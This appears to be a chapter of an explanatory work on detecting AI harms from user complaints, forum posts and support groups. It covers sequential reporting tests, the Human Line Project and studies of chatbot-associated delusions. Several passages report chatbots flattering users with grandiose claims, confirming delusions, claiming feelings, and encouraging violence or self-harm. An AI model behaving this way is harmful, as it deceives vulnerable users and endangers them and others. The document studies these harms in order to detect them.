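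A company that checks only once a week may not need a test designed for unlimited checks. In *Let Them Peek* (2026), Perini, Garrard and colleagues, who work on product experiments at Meta, regard a fixed schedule of checks as more efficient. They also warn that a platform's figures for one day closely resemble those for the next, which breaks the usual assumption that new data are independent. The basic version of the reporting test also assumes independence, so it would be wrong to count complaints from fifty people who read the same post as fifty separate pieces of evidence. Dai and colleagues say this assumption can be relaxed.

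### Myocarditis after vaccination

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on a case where the answer was already known. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. Doctors had described individual cases early in 2021, and later analyses of reports and medical records showed which groups were most affected. Dai and colleagues asked how soon the reports in the American vaccine scheme could have revealed the pattern.

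The researchers fed the reports that mentioned myocarditis to the tests in the order they arrived. They divided people by sex and age into 29 groups and accepted a 10% chance of any false alarm. Men aged 18 to 29 were the first group that every test flagged.

| Test | Reports needed at β = 2 | Reports needed at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick counting test | 34 (22 February 2021) | 70 (30 March) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) |
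| Strict counting test | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) |

Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May, after 241 to 530 reports at β = 2. Most boys in that age group could not get the vaccine until then.

These are small numbers of reports, but the real order was fairly favourable to early detection. Young men had probably made up more of the early reports, before boys became eligible. The researchers also shuffled the reports 100 times. Within the first 100 reports, the strict counting test flagged a group in only about 20 of the shuffles, the betting test in about 80, and the quick test in all 100.

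The researchers chose β = 2 based on a second result, about mistaken reports. They assumed that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average person's rate of sending reports of any kind. If so, mistakes alone can't give a group more than twice its share of reports, so a group that exceeds this must include some people who really had myocarditis. That doesn't establish that the vaccine caused it, because if young men were more prone to myocarditis anyway, they would send more than their share of reports even about a harmless vaccine. Official monitoring more often compares reports with the historical rate of the illness, sometimes group by group, which handles this problem better.

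The researchers also had to estimate p, because the government published vaccination rates by age and by sex but not by both together. They multiplied the two rates, which assumes that men made up the same share of vaccinated people at every age. A moderate error in p would matter little for a group with several times its expected share of reports, but it could change the result for a group near the threshold.

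### Refused mortgages

The second experiment was harder. The journalists Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner had found in 2021 that American lenders refused applicants of some races more often than financially similar white applicants. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints from refused applicants could have revealed such a pattern. They used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

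No such complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, from 10% of those in the worst position to 90% of those in the best. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, the people with the worst finances complained most, so most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm. The table gives the betting test's results, averaged over 100 random orders of the complaints. The figure in brackets is the true relative risk of the first group the test flagged.

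| β | Healthiest applicants complain most | Everyone refused complains | Healthiest applicants complain least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 reports (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The test found groups that actually suffered the harm more often, even when most complaints were irrelevant. The irrelevant complaints made it flag a group sooner, but that group was somewhat less badly affected. The strict counting test was much slower. At β = 1.8, with the healthiest applicants complaining most, it flagged no group within 40,000 reports in any of the 100 runs. The quick counting test needed only 60 to 85 reports at β = 1.2, but the groups it flagged first had lower relative risks, between 1.50 and 1.62.

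The test performed better than its mathematical guarantee. When the applicants with the least healthy finances complained most, one group's reports per harm reached 2.7 times the average. With β = 1.8 and b = 2.7, the guaranteed relative risk is only 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. The test still worked because the groups that lenders refused most often overall were mostly the same groups they refused most often despite healthy finances. That might not be true of another lender or another kind of harm.

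Making the test more demanding by raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it as reports accumulate, which doesn't invalidate the test. Adding groups has a much smaller effect. The betting test's target is £290 for 29 groups and £1,150 for 115, but when the money grows by a steady percentage, reaching a target four times as high takes less than four times as long.

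### Where the test can fail

The test requires p, each group's share of users, which usually only the developer can calculate. OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT in each country, but an outside group that collects complaints does not. Even the developer may not know which users are self-employed. Researchers without usage figures have to use stand-ins, some better than others. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the miles self-driving cars drove in California, which the state records. For deepfakes, they had to count the "stars", a kind of bookmark, that programmers gave to eight popular pieces of software. Nobody knows how many fake videos correspond to a star. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible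 figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, which seems wise.

A harm that affects all users equally doesn't change each group's share of the reports. If the tax chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 8% for all its users, the number of reports will grow, but the self-employed will still send the same share of them. The test could have missed the sycophantic update of April 2025 for the same reason, because that update seemed to affect nearly everyone.

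Reports can also be grouped by what people used instead of who they are. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping reports about a medication by batch, and a developer could group complaints by model version or server. If the 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic at first sent to the wrong servers had produced 4% of the complaints, that would have been five times their share. To flag a group this small at β = 2 and α = 5%, the strict counting test would need about 7,500 complaints, and the betting test at least about 250. Only Anthropic could have run either test, because users can't see which server answers them.

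Publicity distorts this test less than it distorts a simple count. If a newspaper tells all its readers how to complain and they are typical users, the total rises but each group's share stays the same. Publicity distorts the test when it reaches some groups and not others. If an association of self-employed people sends its members a link to the complaint form, their reports per harm will rise, perhaps well above the b the developer had assumed.

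A campaign can also hide evidence of a problem. Suppose that self-employed people make up 10% of users but have sent 100 of 400 reports. A students' union then persuades 600 students to complain about something else. The self-employed now account for 100 of 1,000 reports, so they no longer appear overrepresented, although nothing has changed for them. A developer could reduce this risk by testing each kind of complaint separately, if it can tell the kinds apart. In their proposal for reporting mechanisms, Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings, as a serious concern.

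Even without a campaign, groups also differ in how likely they are to report harm. A person may not know that a complaint form exists, may not write the language it uses, or may expect nobody to read the complaint. A developer could estimate b by asking a random sample of users in each group whether the chatbot had harmed them and whether they had reported it. This survey would also measure the harm directly, but reports are still useful, mainly because surveys are an expensive way to find rare harms. To find a harm that affects one user in 10,000, the developer would have to survey a very large number of people, while reports arrive without anyone having to look for the affected users.

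Publicity distorts collections of news reports even more than it distorts complaint forms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection compiled largely from the news, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some entries covered one person and others covered many, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. One of the larger entries came from an OpenAI statement about its users. Part of the apparent rise may therefore be due to OpenAI's decision to publish that statement in 2025 rather than to a change in how chatbots behaved.

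Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for publicity by including the number of Google searches for "deepfake" in their calculations. This can overcorrect, because if people search for deepfakes after more of them have been defrauded, the adjustment removes some of the real increase along with the effect of publicity. The researchers also had to allow for delay, since incidents with self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to be reported. Without a correction, the latest months look safer than they were.

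Finally, somebody has to choose which event to count. The vaccine test started from myocarditis because doctors already suspected a link, and the mortgage test started from a finding by journalists. The definition of the event also affects the result. The mortgage study counted the financially healthy people refused in each group as a share of all the group's applicants, not just the healthy ones. If 80% of one group and 40% of another are financially healthy, and the lender refuses a tenth of the healthy applicants in each, the rates are 8% and 4%. The test could flag the first group even though the lender treated healthy applicants in both groups identically.

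### Comments about AI scribes

When nobody knows in advance what to count, people's own descriptions may suggest categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how to balance fixed categories with open-ended reports as an unresolved research question. Two studies show what researchers can learn from open-ended reports.

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that doctors in a large American hospital system left in a scribe app between June 2024 and October 2025. A total of 470 doctors used the app in 50,123 appointments, and 55 of them commented on 467 of those appointments (0.93%).

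Software grouped comments with similar meanings, much as Clio does with conversations. The first run left 148 comments ungrouped, many of them clearly about safety, and one of its groups consisted of 15 comments that said only "comprehensive". The researchers removed four groups that were unrelated to safety or were mostly praise, then ran the software again. The largest group in the second run had 72 comments about medication. The scribe had misspelled drug names, recorded the wrong doses or left out instructions for changing a dose gradually. Other comments described diagnoses the patient did not have, or statements credited to the wrong person in the room.

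The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It seems to have existed mainly because one sleep specialist commented a great deal, so its size is weak evidence that the scribe was bad at sleep medicine. Dai and colleagues therefore limited each doctor to ten comments and grouped them again. A sleep group still appeared, with 13 comments. At least two doctors must have written them, but two is still very few. The researchers concluded only that the scribe had made such mistakes, not that it made more of them in sleep medicine than elsewhere.

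One doctor submitted 151 comments while 415 submitted none, which is an extreme form of the problem of b. Those 415 may have had no trouble, or they may have corrected the notes without telling anyone. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist and decline to say how common the problems are.

An audit can come closer to that figure because it examines notes whether or not a doctor complained. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes written by three commercial scribes. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and 618 findings survived. One in three notes had at least one, far above the 0.93% of appointments that drew a comment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the products differed, some of the consultations in the audit were invented and many comments had nothing to do with safety. Even so, a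 gap that wide suggests that doctors leave most errors unreported. Fox and colleagues also warn that audits' results differ, partly because each audit counts errors differently.

Grouping comments can hide a serious problem that only one person has noticed. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another scribe, whose makers collected 107 comments in about three months and linked each one to an investigation. One investigation concerned a patient's information appearing in another patient's record. A single comment about such an error would not form a group, but it warrants investigation before a second one arrives.

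### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts written by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. People had written these posts without being asked, whereas the hospital doctors had a form to fill in. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that here learned to describe each post by a few of 128 possible features. A language model then named the features, for example "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy", and checked which posts fitted them.

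Posts about therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to climb around the time OpenAI released GPT‑4o in May 2024, but OpenAI had also introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024. Dai and colleagues considered only the dates of twelve major releases as possible turning points, so they would have attributed a change with some other cause to a nearby release. They do not formally claim that GPT‑4o caused the rise.

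They then asked how early someone could have noticed. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, uses a test from the same family as the betting test and raises an alert when a feature has become at least 5% more common than before. It would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before the sycophantic update made GPT‑4o's behaviour a public issue.

That date came from features the network had learned from posts up to April 2024. With the features it had learned in ChatGPT's first 16 weeks, the method never raised an alert, probably because the early version of the therapy feature didn't fit the later posts well enough. A developer that had fixed its categories in early 2023 would have missed the change, even with careful counting. People also had to decide which features to watch. Posts expressing gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same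 time, and this might have been a useful warning, but probably nobody would have thought to monitor gratitude.

An alert about therapy does not necessarily mean that people are reporting harm. About 20% of the posts that mentioned therapy but not companionship told a personal story of ChatGPT's good effects, compared with 1.8% of posts overall. Because each topic is measured as a share of the forum's posts, it can also seem to fade when people start posting about something else, although the researchers found no sign that this explained their main results. People who post on Reddit are younger, more often male and better educated than the general population, and they write about what strikes them as new or upsetting.

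The clearest example came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5. In the following week, 1,332 posts complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations, and at least 30.5% of them involved emotional support or attachment. By OpenAI's count, only about 2% of messages to ChatGPT involved these subjects. Dai and colleagues regard the gap as some evidence of how strongly the change affected these users. In the terms of the earlier test, their share of the complaints was about fifteen times their share of messages. But the first share is of forum posts and the second is of messages from all users, and someone who has just lost a companion may be far more likely to post than someone who now gets worse help with spreadsheets. If these users were fifteen times as likely to post about a harm, that could explain the gap even if the change harmed them no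 more often than other users.

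## What happens when harmed users compare experiences

Most of the people who posted about ChatGPT on Reddit had never met, and counting their posts for research does not put them in touch with each other. In the spring of 2025 Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec, began writing to some of them. He founded the Human Line Project, which is probably the closest thing AI users have to a consciousness-raising group.

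### From a web form to a support group

Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, traces Brisson's involvement to March 2025, when a relative wrote to the family that he had developed a sentient AI, based on ChatGPT, that was capable of love. Within a week the relative had cut off everyone but Brisson. When police came to his home, he seemed not to have eaten or slept for days, and they took him to a psychiatric hospital. He had no history of mental illness. He kept writing to the chatbot from the ward, and it replied that it would never leave him.

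Brisson found very little information about such cases, so he made questionnaires and sent them to people who had described similar experiences in public, mostly on Reddit. He got about ten replies in the first week, six of which described a hospitalisation or a death, and he learned that his family was not the only one affected. These replies cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots lead to a crisis, because everyone he wrote to had already posted about one.

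Brisson contacted Allan Brooks, among others, after Brooks's complaint to OpenAI had achieved nothing. Brooks told Patriquin that Brisson was the first person he had talked to who knew exactly what he meant. A few of them started a group chat, which later moved to Discord, a platform for private online communities. In July 2025 Harrison Dupré's *Support Group Launches for People Suffering “AI Psychosis”* reported just over two dozen active members. Later counts come from her follow-up, *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*; NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026); an Observer investigation, Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026); The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*, which draws on the BBC; and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks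 your brain*.

| When | Members of the support group | Accounts of harm collected | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over two dozen active | Over 50 | Harrison Dupré |
| November 2025 | | Over 240 | Patriquin |
| Late 2025 | Nearly 200 | Nearly 250 | Harrison Dupré |
| January 2026 | About 200 | | NPR |
| April 2026 | | 376 | Pulitzer Center |
| May 2026 | | 414, from 31 countries | The Asia Business Daily |
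| Later in 2026 | About 400 | | The Hustle |

The two middle columns count different things, since people can submit an account without joining the group. All the accounts come from the person affected or from a relative or friend, and nobody has checked them all against medical records. The number of accounts grew about eightfold in ten months, but Brooks and Brisson appeared in the New York Times, on CNN and elsewhere during that time, and the publicity alone could have produced much of the rise.

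### Words and plots that kept coming up

Members compared their chats and found the same odd words in many of them, including "recursion", "glyph", "sigil", "flamebearer" and "spiral". A software developer in the group had watched a friend's family fall apart after the friend's wife became deluded. The developer searched the web for words connected to her delusions and found hundreds of pages, posts and manifestos by people who seemed to be going through something similar.

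When the same word turns up in several members' chats, coincidence is a less likely explanation if the word is rare. Suppose that three of 20 members find "flamebearer" in their chats, and that by chance it would appear in only one long conversation in 1,000. The chance of three or more members finding it is about one in a million. That figure overstates the evidence, because nobody chose the word in advance and members noticed it only because it recurred. If 10,000 equally rare words could have caught their attention, the chance that at least one would recur like this is about 1%, so coincidence is still a poor explanation.

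But the words may recur because the same model tends to write the same things to different people, or because users copied them from one another's posts into their own chats. The developer can't tell which from his search. He also can't tell what share of deluded users talk about glyphs and sigils, because he searched for those words and so found only people who had used them.

The stories resembled one another too. The group's moderators sort most delusions into scientific ones, about impossible breakthroughs in mathematics or physics, and spiritual or conspiratorial ones. Brooks has since added a third kind, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in every personal quarrel. He says the scientific delusions can be easier to break because a calculation can be shown to be wrong, whereas it is hard to tell someone that a religious belief is wrong.

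Several members first suspected that they were deluded when they came across someone else with a similar delusion. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, believed that he and ChatGPT were training all language models to feel empathy, and he talked to it from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m. He began to suspect a delusion when he saw Brooks on CNN. A man whom NPR calls James had spent $900 on a computer to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI. A few paragraphs into a newspaper article about Brooks, he realised that the same thing had happened to him.

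Comparison worked so well here partly because the chatbot had told Nicholls that he was "the only person" uniquely qualified to make these discoveries. If it tells a hundred people the same thing, it must be wrong about at least ninety-nine of them. A user can't make that argument from his own chat alone, however carefully he reads it, but he can once he meets another user who was told this. He doesn't need to know how many other users there are or why the chatbot makes such claims.

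### How the meetings work

At first almost anyone could join. Some people who were still deep in a delusion posted long messages, often written by AI, or argued that their discoveries were real. Moderators now talk to each applicant by video before letting them in. New members write an introduction explaining why they came, and can read everyone else's. Some only read for a few days, or join a call with their camera and microphone off.

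By 2026 the group was holding four online meetings a week, with about 20 people attending each week. Members who have had delusions themselves, known as "spiralers", have their own channel, and so do friends and family. Spiralers often want to discuss their delusions in detail, which can be painful for someone whose husband or wife still believes in one. Dex, a moderator whose marriage ended after his wife began talking to what she took for spirits in ChatGPT, finds it hardest when a new member still speaks of a chatbot with reverence. Everyone can also join a weekly call, and Dex says that hearing how important and understood the spiralers had felt helped him see what his wife got from the chatbot. After months with a chatbot that never objected to anything, James found it difficult to have "a conversation that had any friction", and he values the disagreement in the group.

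Group members, like people who fill in a complaint form, come because something has already gone wrong, so their agreement can't show that the problem is widespread. But they live in different countries, some had a psychiatric history and others didn't, and they used different chatbots, including Gemini, Claude and the companion app Replika. These differences make it harder to blame all the harm on one product or one kind of person.

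The group's purpose has also changed. NPR reports that members used to spend much of their time studying transcripts and learning how language models work, but now mainly support each other. A smaller set of members went on discussing causes in a separate channel. Hanisch's complaint about women's groups that offered support but never got round to analysis would be a little unfair here, because members may be recovering from a psychiatric emergency. The project also passes accounts and chat logs to researchers, who can do some of the analysis for them.

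### Shame and self-blame

Members speak of shame more than almost anything else. Brooks said that the embarrassment and isolation he felt when his delusion ended were among the worst parts. A member in Toronto told Harrison Dupré that when he described his experience on open forums, people replied that he must have had a pre-existing condition and that the user, not the model, was at fault. Brisson thinks that meeting others "really helps with the self-shaming", because members see that the others aren't crazy or stupid and conclude that they aren't either. Members of Hanisch's group had stopped blaming themselves in much the same way.

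In the spring of 2025, after weeks of long conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, a sign-maker in the west of England named Jim stopped sleeping and became convinced that it was alive. He had more reason than most to blame himself. The Observer reports that he had a difficult childhood, a brief heroin addiction in his 20s and a later diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, though he had never been psychotic before. He suspected that Grok was making him ill, but when he tried to tell his family and doctors, he couldn't get the words out. They encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still, and the staff on the psychiatric ward let him keep his devices.

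After he recovered, Jim wondered whether it had been a freak episode due to his own history. Then he read about Brisson and called him, and Brisson said he knew of hundreds of similar cases. Jim told the mental health worker supporting him, who agreed that his experience matched a growing number of cases. Jim's story resembles Carmita Wood's, except that his illness was probably part of the reason he couldn't explain himself.

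The call gave Jim good evidence that a chatbot could have contributed to his breakdown, but it didn't rule out his history as another cause. A person with his history might need to be more careful than others with the next chatbot, which is a reason for a support group not to reassure its members too much.

### From stories to evidence

The project's most important contribution to research so far is the study of chat logs that Moore and colleagues published in 2026. People often forget or reinterpret what happened to them during a delusion, but the logs preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users.

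The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 28 codes for what a message might contain. One code marks messages in which the chatbot implies it has feelings, and another marks messages in which the user expresses loneliness. They then used a Google model to score how well each code applied to each message, given the three messages before it. To check the scores, people labelled 560 messages, and the model's labels matched the majority's 77.9% of the time. The model did much worse on some codes. Its labels for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities matched people's hardly more often than expected by chance.

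Six codes count towards the figure of over 70% for sycophantic messages. One is for repeating back what the user has just said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of messages. A chatbot that helps with tax returns might do that too. Another is for telling the user that he or his ideas have grand significance, which the chatbots did in 37.5% of messages. That seems far less likely in ordinary conversations, although the study had none to compare.

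The most worrying results concern violence. Users expressed thoughts of harming others in 82 messages, which two researchers checked by hand. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases and encouraged or assisted it in a third. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated it 9.9% of the time. These failures matter even if they are rare among all users.

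Moore and colleagues recruited some participants through their own survey, advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied other logs after removing names and similar details, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to read or showed no sign of delusions. All 19 users showed signs of delusions because of this selection, so the result doesn't show how common delusions are among people who complain about chatbots.

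A sample of conversations chosen because they involved harm can show how such conversations unfold message by message, but not how common they are or what caused them. For example, after a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely both to write romantic messages and to stay longer.

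OpenAI and Google gave the researchers free use of their models, and OpenAI also made a gift. Other money came from the US National Science Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. The Human Line Project has an interest opposed to OpenAI's, since it refers people to lawyers who are suing the company, and Brooks is one of the plaintiffs. None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, which are unflattering to the companies. But outsiders can't repeat the count because the logs are private, though they can examine the codes and the software.

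A larger study, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), co-authored by Brisson, used the project's written accounts. It began with 237 survey responses and kept the 185 that were detailed enough, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew them. Researchers judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of these, or 55.1%. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Fifty of the 102 accounts described the chatbot validating the delusion. The true number may well be higher, since people who never saw a user's chats can't report what was in them.

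Some evidence comes from people who did not join the group. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He recovered after treatment, and seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case supports that view, but mania often first appears at about his age, and talking to a chatbot all night can be an early symptom of mania as well as a cause.

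Researchers can give different chatbots the same conversation, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT‑5 with GPT‑4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) cut real transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals into 589 conversation histories and tested how various models responded to them. It found that contemporary chatbots still showed the behaviours typical of such spirals. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher in New York, tested chatbots with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. The Observer reports that Grok 4.1, GPT‑4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions, while GPT‑5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. Newer models have since replaced all five.

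These tests avoid the worst problem with the original stories, which is that the 18 people who told them are unrepresentative. That doesn't matter if the aim is to find out how a model answers those people. Their stories also supplied a test that an engineer would have struggled to invent.

### When strangers test a system together

Users can also investigate a system without joining a group. Shen, DeVos and colleagues named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) and argued that ordinary users find problems that formal tests miss, even when they know little about how the software works.

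A well-known case began in September 2020, when a Canadian university employee, Colin Madland, posted pictures of a video call to show that Zoom's software had erased a Black colleague's head. Other people noticed that Twitter's preview had cropped the picture to show only Madland, who is white. Strangers began testing the cropping. One put a photograph of the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long image and Barack Obama at the other, then swapped them, and the preview showed McConnell both times. Thousands of people shared the results. When Twitter's researchers tested the cropping systematically, they found that it departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8% in favour of women over men. The company stopped cropping most pictures automatically in 2021. The users were right about the racial bias, but the examples that spread made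 it look much larger than it was, and most users missed the bias in favour of women.

Users who investigate an algorithm together often do different parts of the work. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied 17,984 tweets from four such cases. Some tweets proposed an explanation or supplied test results, while others spread the news, added background or pressed somebody to act. The person who starts an investigation may therefore never run a test, and the people who publicise it may not understand it. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, used interviews, diaries and workshops, and found that users' own experience of bias strongly guided their searches for harmful behaviour. Comparing notes with others helped them interpret what they found.

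The complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 followed the same pattern. Anyone could ask ChatGPT about an absurd business idea and post the answer within a minute. A delusion that takes three weeks to develop is hard to share this way, because strangers can't reproduce it with one prompt, the evidence fills thousands of pages, and the person who has it is usually ashamed or still believes it. Comparing cases like that requires a smaller, more private group, and people with the patience to read the logs.

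### "AI psychosis" and "spirals"

Journalists popularised the term "AI psychosis" in the summer of 2025, and many members of the support group use it, but it is not a diagnosis. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* explains that clinicians usually use "psychosis" to mean a serious loss of contact with reality, which can include hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions. Someone who wrongly believes he has solved physics, but otherwise thinks and perceives normally, has a delusion and may have none of the other symptoms. Moore and colleagues therefore write of "AI delusions", which names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues use "AI-associated delusions".

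The term "AI psychosis" also implies that AI is known to cause psychosis, just as "alcohol poisoning" implies that alcohol caused the poisoning. The word "associated" avoids that implication. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist and one of Moore's co-authors, told Scientific American that AI can set off a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

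The group's own word for these experiences is "spiral". It came partly from users' transcripts, where it kept appearing, and partly from the way one conversation leads deeper into the next. The word describes what happened without giving a diagnosis. That suits the evidence fairly well, because nearly half of the 185 accounts did not clearly describe delusions. Some people had become compulsively attached to a chatbot or had stopped sleeping, and "psychosis" would misdescribe their trouble. But "spiral" is also vague enough to cover cases that have little in common.

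The word people choose affects who comes forward. A woman who has spent six months in love with a chatbot may not recognise herself in an article about psychosis, or may not want to. But a dramatic name attracts attention, and Jim might not have stopped scrolling for a milder headline. Moore and colleagues hope a vocabulary for such experiences will let more people report them and get help, much as the term "sexual harassment" did.

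### Agreeing on the wrong cause

Other people instead took the same repeated words as a sign of contact with a mystical force. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, summarises a report in The Verge about Adele Lopez, an AI researcher who found a strange pattern across thousands of chatbot conversations and called it "spiralism". Users described the force, "the Spiral", as connected with consciousness, hidden physics and rights for AI, and felt a duty to spread the word. Some started websites or newsletters and tried to build communities, though many attracted hardly any readers.

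The spiralists were right that the chatbots were saying similar things to different people. They attributed this to a hidden intelligence, while the Human Line Project's members attributed it to the way companies build chatbots. More examples of chatbots using the word "spiral" would not have settled the matter, because both explanations predict them, but their other predictions differ. If a superhuman intelligence had been working with Brooks, his formula should have convinced a mathematician, or at least another chatbot, but it convinced neither. A new version of a model should behave differently if the similarity comes from how companies train their models, and the tests of GPT‑4o and GPT‑5.2 suggest that it does.

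One of the project members' theories is probably wrong or at least incomplete. In July 2025 they pointed out that many spirals had begun or worsened in late April and early May, and linked this to an update that let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. But the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o came out in the last week of April, and Pollak and other experts regard that episode as the clearest evidence that companies can shape what their users believe. Memory may have made the flattery worse for some people. Neither change can explain what happened to Brisson's relative, who was in hospital by March, or to Jim, who was using another company's chatbot.

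Asking members about their settings might help less than they expect, because a setting that is common in the group may be just as common among all users. If 90% of all ChatGPT users had the memory feature switched on, about 36 members of a group of 40 would be expected to have it on even if the feature were harmless. Members would learn more by comparing people whose settings differed, or by finding out whether anyone's conversations changed on the day the feature arrived.

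A group that admits only people with good experiences can make the opposite mistake. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community for people with AI companions. Its members also compare experiences and are relieved to find one another. They describe companions that helped people leave abusive relationships or stay calm during medical procedures, and they defend one another against critics. Members of each community hear almost entirely one view of chatbots, largely because of who joins.

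The Human Line Project can't simply invite everyone who disagrees. Brooks says he gets as many emails from people who insist they were never deluded as from people like Chad Nicholls, and moderators had good reasons for keeping active believers out. Yet if the group treated every denial as a symptom, it would repeat the mistake in Sarachild's outline, where a woman's satisfaction with her marriage could count as resistance. It would be fairer to check the claim. If a man says his chatbot discovered a new theorem, a mathematician can read the proof, and since AI now proves new theorems, such a claim may occasionally be true.

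The group could adopt some safeguards with little effort. New members can now read everyone else's introduction before writing their own, which is comforting but means that later accounts may borrow words and explanations from earlier ones. Moderators could ask each person to write down, before reading anything, when the trouble began, which chatbot and version they used, and what they think caused it. They could also ask for the original logs. A chatbot user often has a dated record of every word from before he heard of anyone else's spiral, whereas a woman telling her group in New York in 1968 how her husband had behaved had only her memory to rely on.

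## Harms that users do not notice or do not object to

Complaint forms and support groups like the Human Line Project's depend on people who know that something has gone wrong. But a user may enjoy a conversation that is harming him, or get an answer that looks reasonable until he sees what somebody else got. The harm may also fall on someone who has never used the chatbot. Developers will receive few reports of such harms, however easy they make reporting.

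### Conversations that users liked

In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere sampled 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) asked how often such conversations might leave people less in charge of their own lives. They defined a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

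They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her picture of reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature, against her own values. Or it could draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to have one of these effects. They used Clio, which let them study the chats without reading them. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". The larger model also checked for signs that an effect had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

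| What Claude may distort | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with signs that it had happened | How users rated conversations with such signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.048% | Better than average |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to Claude as a matter of course | None found | Worse than average |
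| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.018% | Worse than average |

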